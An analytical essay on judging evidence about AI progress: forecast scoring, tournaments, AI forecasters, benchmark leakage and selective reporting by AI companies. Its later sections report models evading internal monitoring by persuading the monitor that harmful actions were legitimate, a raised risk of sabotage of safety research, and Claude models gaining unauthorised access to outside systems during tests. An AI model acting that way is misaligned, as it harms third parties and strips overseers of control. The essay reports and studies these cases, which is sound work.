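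One of the best-known questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and outdo any human programmer. Nobody can measure objectively which description fits best, so the institute asked each expert to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030. It can count the votes then and reward the experts who predicted them well.

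The average guess was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave to the scenarios. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of a win.

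Two experts with very different beliefs can give almost the same answer when asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid" to describe progress. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. This expert answers 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5%. The other is certain that progress will be moderate but answers 25%, expecting that share of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Averaging more of these answers doesn't show how likely anyone thinks rapid progress is.

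One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. After further criticism from the blogger titotal and others, the institute corrected the report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That same month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the old version, telling blog readers that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of that scenario.

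The forum post also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. With no lower option, the list might have pushed people towards higher expectations. The slow scenario now looks too cautious in at least one area, because it had AI rarely solving difficult problems in new ways by 2030, and AI had gone well past that in mathematics by October 2026. The concern about method still holds, though, because the institute would have to test a different set of scenarios to find out how much the list affected the answers.

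### What a median is good evidence of

A survey median is good evidence of what a group of people say when asked a particular question, and that can be enough to settle some disputes. Grace notes that people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. The 2024 results make this claim very hard to defend. Even if researchers who saw at least a 10% chance had been five times as likely to respond as everyone else, about one in six of those invited would hold that view.

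Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named extinction as their main concern in answer to an open question. People can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still mention something more immediate when nobody prompts them. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the 2024 survey, 34% said that faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower and 29% said the current pace.

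Comparisons are more reliable than individual figures if the question's wording stays the same. In a LEAP survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. The date was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The wording may have pushed all three dates in the same direction, but it probably doesn't explain why the public's date was so much later.

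In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The questions stayed nearly identical, so the sharp move to earlier dates after 2022 is good evidence that researchers changed their minds. It also shows how loosely they held their views about the distant future. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for every task moved 13 years and the date for every occupation moved 48.

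The date is weak evidence of when machines will be able to do everything people do. A reader with no other information could use the survey to estimate a very wide range of dates, but someone with direct evidence about recent models should give it little weight. Grace also regards the forecasts as rough and thinks they are a better reason to study the issues urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

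## Forecasts checked against what happened

Many forecasts about AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026 can already be checked, unlike survey forecasts for 2047. The results so far give a first idea of who predicts AI well over a year or two, and whether a simple trend line would have done just as well.

### How forecasts are scored

One outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they may have misjudged it or just been unlucky. Graders therefore average over many questions. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

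Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A person who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

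Suppose a forecaster predicts which of ten AI start-ups a larger company will buy within a year. They give one start-up a 60% chance and the others 20% each, and only the first one gets bought. Their score is (0.4² + 9 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.052, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew only that about one start-up in ten gets bought each year could have answered 10% for all of them and scored (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09. The forecaster's knowledge of the companies therefore improved the score from 0.09 to 0.052.

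A score therefore needs a baseline. For questions about amounts, the two simplest baselines are "no change", which assumes that today's figure will stay the same, and "the trend continues", which extends recent growth.

Without a baseline, even a long record is hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48% would be poor for predictions of likely events, but most of these were of unusual ones, such as a particular merger collapsing. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Many of the misses came true after their deadline. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, and by 2022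 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

A small gain over a baseline can still be valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. But the sports model, which used the teams' records, beat a model based only on which team was at home by just 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4 points, half the gain from using the teams' records.

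### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in one of these fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows how likely each group had thought the AI results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

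| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The choice of scoring rule affects how bad these forecasts look. If the olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, so both did terribly and the experts were only slightly better. But the experts had given the result almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. A *logarithmic score* gives that difference much more weight because it compares probabilities by their ratio.

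The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all the questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Expecting rapid change helped the experts on AI but hurt them on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the third percentile of the tournament.

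Yet individual forecasters didn't beat either simple baseline. One reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors predicting no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical participant and one more accurate than five in six of the others. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Most of the group underestimated how fast AI would progress, so the median did too.

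The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The tournament therefore gives no reason to trust optimists about extinction over pessimists, or the reverse. Accuracy and beliefs about risk could still be related, because chance affects anyone's score on 38 questions and would weaken any real correlation.

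### A survey that came closer

The 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, did much better. At the start of 2025, they forecast several measures of AI for the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3 model, whose results reached some respondents late.

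| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
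| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by 9. SWE-bench Verified was also the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held the scores down, because estimates at the time put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found faults in about 16% of the tasks, so the forecast of 88% may have been higher than any model could fairly score.

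It is harder to say whether the medians beat a trend line. The o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and a trend line would give very different forecasts depending on how much of that jump the forecaster extended.

The median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the starting value, an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. Even from that base, many respondents expected revenue only to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion. It actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

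The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and respondents had to predict a company's decision as well as the technology.

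### Why the two groups did so differently

Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they followed AI closely. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so familiarity with recent results may have helped more than expecting fast progress did. This would also fit the tournament, where experts gave the AI results about two and a half times as much probability, on average, as superforecasters did.

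The tournament's forecasters also had to look further ahead. They answered before ChatGPT existed, and up to three years before some of the results. Errors in a growth rate compound. If something triples every year and a forecaster expects it to double, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three.

Neither explanation accounts for the revenue forecast, which the same people made for the same one-year period as their accurate benchmark forecasts. The type of question must matter too. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so forecasters have little room to underestimate a score that starts at 72%. Revenue has no such limit, and respondents had only a few years of figures to extrapolate. But the tournament's worst misses were also on tests of AI ability, so that type of question doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts.

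Because the two groups differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. A fair test would give both kinds of forecaster the same questions over the same period. LEAP, the institute's recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, comes close to doing this.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's experts underestimated AI even over a single year. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

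That comparison overstates the experts' error. A reader pointed out under the post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one standard error is about 12 points. The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, and a record on a short test usually includes some luck. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, so the forecast for 2026 was clearly too low. But these results are weak evidence of how far ability had exceeded it.

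Forecasts of FrontierMath scores were no more accurate. Todd, a panel member, expected the best score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the other members. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time, would be at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

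A trend line would have given higher forecasts. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 5.8 hours by the end of December. Even the slower trend since 2019, with a doubling every 196 days, gives 3.7 hours, more than any group's median. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours, close to the faster trend, and in October he thought it was on track. The 80% horizon is uncertain because it depends heavily on the curve METR fits. But the panel's medians implied that progress would slow down, and simply extending the trend would probably have been more accurate.

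### Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 article compares many forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts did better but were still too cautious. Forecasts were too low for revenue as well as for benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

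Todd thinks only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and "only a little" so. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The upper end of that range is three times as long as predicted, which some readers would consider more than a little too optimistic.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he graded his own. Three of his five forecasts for LEAP fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two were much too low. He acknowledges the misses and gives two reasons for them. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when steady exponential progress would have taken the score from 10% to 20%.

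The timing of the comparison also favours its conclusion. The best score can exceed a forecast for the end of 2026 at any time during the year, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until the year is over. Someone who checks in October will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even among forecasts that are right on average. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it was not yet due.

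The misses are also related. If AI progressed faster than expected after 2024, forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue would all be too low for the same reason.

Todd's conclusion also depends on what people were forecasting. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts of how long a task AI can handle in real work have been too high, as Naam found when comparing them with companies' internal data. The record supports raising a typical expert's forecast of next year's benchmark scores, at least while the recent trend lasts, but gives much less reason to raise forecasts of AI's effects on the economy.

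### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and some are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Developers usually build them from ordinary language models plus software that searches for news, breaks a question into parts and combines several answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from July 2026 on the institute's own benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Overall, the institute could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About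 ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in LEAP had expected AI to beat this benchmark in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also barely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better than individuals.

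Good Judgment also objects that the systems may be copying the market's price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price is already a good forecast, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what copying would score on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty. Always answering 50% scores 50, and repeating the price scores about 70.9. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

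Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest. Both beat the price without the correction, and Dominus argues that they don't need it because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute included from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi AI, which attracted attention by coming top on much the same questions, so the winner's curse still applies to its score.

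Contests on new questions avoid relying on an old human baseline. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI system would win the summer cup at 15%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in that cup, and that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

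A 15% chance comes up about one time in seven, so this result is little evidence against the forecasters who gave that probability. It also isn't strong evidence that AI is ahead, because each cup has only about fifty questions and luck heavily affects the order at the top. Partway through the summer cup, only two of the people in the spring cup's top ten were in the top ten again. The entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters.

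Metaculus gets better evidence from its contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. Ten professionals with excellent records form one team, and ten AI systems form the other. Metaculus picks the AI team by its results on a separate set of questions, which prevents lucky scores on the shared questions from deciding who is on the team. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the AI team's score is:

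100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.0, which means it typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be ahead by several points. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone doesn't apply here.

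The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in a combined ranking, down from nine in spring. Adding more AI systems to the team made its forecasts worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, because the weaker systems pulled the combined forecast away from those of the better systems.

Profits from betting are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reported that one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but people heard about this because it was one of the best returns in the market's history. A system that bets can also search hundreds of markets for a few bad prices and ignore the rest, while in a contest it must answer questions someone else chose.

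### Why tests on past events can leak the answer

Waiting for events is slow, so developers also test their systems on questions whose answers are already known. They give the system only information from before the event and compare its forecast with the outcome. They can rerun the same questions after every change, which is impossible with a human forecaster who remembers the answers.

The simplest leak occurs when the model's training data includes the outcome. A model trained on text from June can recall who won an election in May, even if it is told to forecast as if it were April. Search tools can leak answers too. A web page dated before the event may have been updated afterwards, and a search engine may rank an obscure article highly because later events made it important. The choice of questions can also hint at the outcome, if someone asks whether a bank will survive only because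 it later failed.

Removing the outcomes from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tested models whose training data ended at different times between June 2025 and May 2026. It checked a sample of searches by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found no search terms that became relevant only after the forecast date. But the model's training had ended closer to the events, so it knew more about the news of spring 2026 and could search more precisely. The company couldn't rule out that this advantage had affected the ranking.

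The winner's curse also applies when a developer tests fifty versions of a system on the same past questions and keeps the best. A high score on past events is therefore a reason to enter a system in a live contest, but the live score deserves much more weight.

Live contests have so far covered mostly short-term questions. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, but some people want to know how AI will affect the economy by 2040. They may also want *conditional* forecasts, such as how a new law would change the number of accidents if it passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog's author they expected gradual improvement but thought even current systems were probably still behind top superforecasters.

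## What AI companies publish and what they leave out

An AI company chooses which version of its model to test, which benchmarks and how much computing power to use, and which rivals to compare it with. It then sees the results before deciding which to publish, whereas forecasters in a tournament have to commit to an answer before anyone knows the outcome. The published numbers can therefore all be accurate and still give too favourable a picture overall.

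### Which version of the model

Chatbot Arena, the site where people vote for the better of two answers, turns those votes into scores for the models. Ignoring ties, a model with score A should win this share of votes against a model with score B:

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

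Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million votes on 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

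The best of several noisy scores is inflated, but it is hard to say by how much. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose versions have an average score of 1200. In their text, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary of the same section gives about 100 points for only ten. Part of the gain is also real, because a company that tries 20 different versions may find one that voters truly prefer.

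As an experiment, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B to the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about 21 points either side, so a 17-point gap would be expected from chance. Two different versions of a larger Aya model, both good candidates for release according to Cohere's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

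These intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, which allows a rough estimate of how much luck alone could have helped Meta. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would on average score two standard errors too high, or about 22 points. That could lift a model several places in a crowded ranking, but it wouldn't make a mediocre model look like the leader.

Access to Arena's data may matter more than luck. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, and companies get more by submitting more versions of their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's extra training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A company could use the data to please Arena's voters without making its model much better in general, though the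 experiment doesn't show that any company did.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that the site showed their model less often than rival models. Their position gave them a reason to find fault, but the site's operators didn't deny the private testing. The operators replied that any company could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer weren't treated unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use.

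The second point is reasonable for a site that helps people choose a model. But to correct a company's score, a reader still needs to know how many versions the company tried. If the site keeps collecting votes on the exact model that the company released, this part of the inflation will fade, because the new votes aren't affected by the luck that got that version chosen.

Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta hadn't released, and the version that developers could download later ranked 32nd. More votes wouldn't have fixed this, because they would still have been for the unreleased version. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules. *The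 Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which would mean that no single model achieved all of Meta's best scores.

Many users seem to know that such rankings are unreliable. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, who mostly distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests. The sample is tiny, but using Arena as a rough guide fits the evidence.

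### Which test, under which conditions

A company can also choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose a new model is no better than the last one, and the company compares the two on 20 benchmarks, where each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. If it publishes only the five most favourable comparisons, they will show an average gain of about 2.4 points.

With safety tests, the choice of measure can matter even more. Anthropic acknowledged in a research post that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests someone built. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user who needed to be directed to help. A company that published only the refusal rate would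 make this model look safe.

Benchmark design can also favour new models. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of all questions, independently of each other. On a test made only of questions the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A company whose model came out after the exam could therefore report a large lead over those five models that partly reflects how the organisers picked the questions.

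The best-known dispute over testing conditions concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark to be created and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Branford and Kraft recount that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

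When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had reported. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or that the two sets of problems might have differed in difficulty. OpenAI had also changed the model since December to make it faster and more useful in products. Its original announcement had included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch AI's.

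The 25% score was therefore evidence of what an early version of o3 could do with a lot of computing power, while the 10% was a better guide to the model customers could use. Neither score shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a reader in December 2024 couldn't properly weigh that possibility without knowing who had paid for the test and who had seen the answers.

Branford and Kraft argue that such an arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes too far, since Epoch AI ran its own test and published a result much less flattering to its funder. The dispute also casts little doubt on AI's later progress in mathematics, which many other tests and results confirm.

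### Which rivals

A company or researcher can make a new method look good by comparing it with a poor alternative, known as a *weak baseline*. As evidence of reporting bias in machine learning, *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 finding that 79% of papers compare only against weak baselines.

McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, mainly those that describe fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Allowing for chance, the share in similar papers is probably between 70% and 88%. The review didn't cover language models, and the 79% excludes papers that didn't claim to beat the standard method.

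A baseline can be weak even when its measurements are correct. Suppose a neural network solves an equation in one second with an error of 1%, and a traditional program takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.001%. The network looks 100 times as fast. But if the traditional program can run at lower precision and reach a 1% error in half a second, it is twice as fast as the network. A fair comparison holds either the accuracy or the running time equal, and uses the best traditional method available.

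Rankings built from research papers leave out such details. Timmer and colleagues re-examined 43 papers from which an earlier project had collected 295 top results for its leaderboards. The papers contained 3,568 results in all, more than half of them baselines, so the leaderboards left out over 90% of the published results. Company announcements need to be checked for omissions too. A table comparing a new model with a rival's should show whether both had the same scaffold and computing budget, and whether the rival has released a better model since the one in the table.

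### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most important evidence for safety claims is often inside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) was low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims in its argument. It says that the models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed any severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. It also says that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The company lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

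METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight, since the reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

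METR agreed that the risk was low. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR based this judgment mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Models improve, so if the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for the next one.

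METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. One problem was that Anthropic's tests of whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. The incidents also included a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which made METR doubt the argument.

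The internal version of the report contained examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, of worrying behaviour by earlier models and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also raised its estimate of the risk that models would sabotage safety research in two of the ways the report considered. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, and that people try to defeat the whole monitoring system, since testing its parts separately could miss weaknesses.

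A reader who saw only the public report would therefore have judged the overall risk roughly correctly but trusted the monitoring too much. METR had found a similar mismatch in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's previous report about AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

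### When a search finds nothing

Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents shows how easily a search can miss a problem. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

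Anthropic's July count of three incidents covered only the transcripts that its AI agents had searched, about 141,000 records of what its models did. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the set in August, while gathering material to give to METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

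Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is useful because it tests whether the search can detect a real incident, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't rule out a search that misses about half of them. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same partner. The search may be worse at finding incidents that look different, especially if they leave no sign of internet access.

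The wider search is still much stronger evidence than the first one. It covered far more transcripts, and Anthropic explained how it worked and how the earlier search had failed. Anthropic could get a better estimate of what the search misses by planting realistic fake incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

### Two claims about cryptography

In late 2026, Anthropic made two claims about the mathematics that keeps online communication secret. Outsiders could check almost all of one but had to take much of the other on trust.

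The first is about numbers called seeds, from which the designers of some widely used US encryption standards generated *elliptic curves*, the mathematical objects this kind of encryption is based on. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found their origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock.

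Although this answer was hard to find, anyone can check it by running the generator from the right starting value and seeing whether it produces the seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so it has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. Even after trying a trillion starting values, someone with the wrong generator would have about a one in 10³⁶ chance of matching a particular seed. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic about where the seeds came from.

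Readers have to trust Anthropic's account of how Claude found the answer. Reproducing the seeds doesn't show how long the model took, what help it had, or how many other famous puzzles Anthropic gave it without success. The result is nearly conclusive about the seeds, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of what Claude can do with another puzzle.

The second claim came on 5 December. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies announced that each had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

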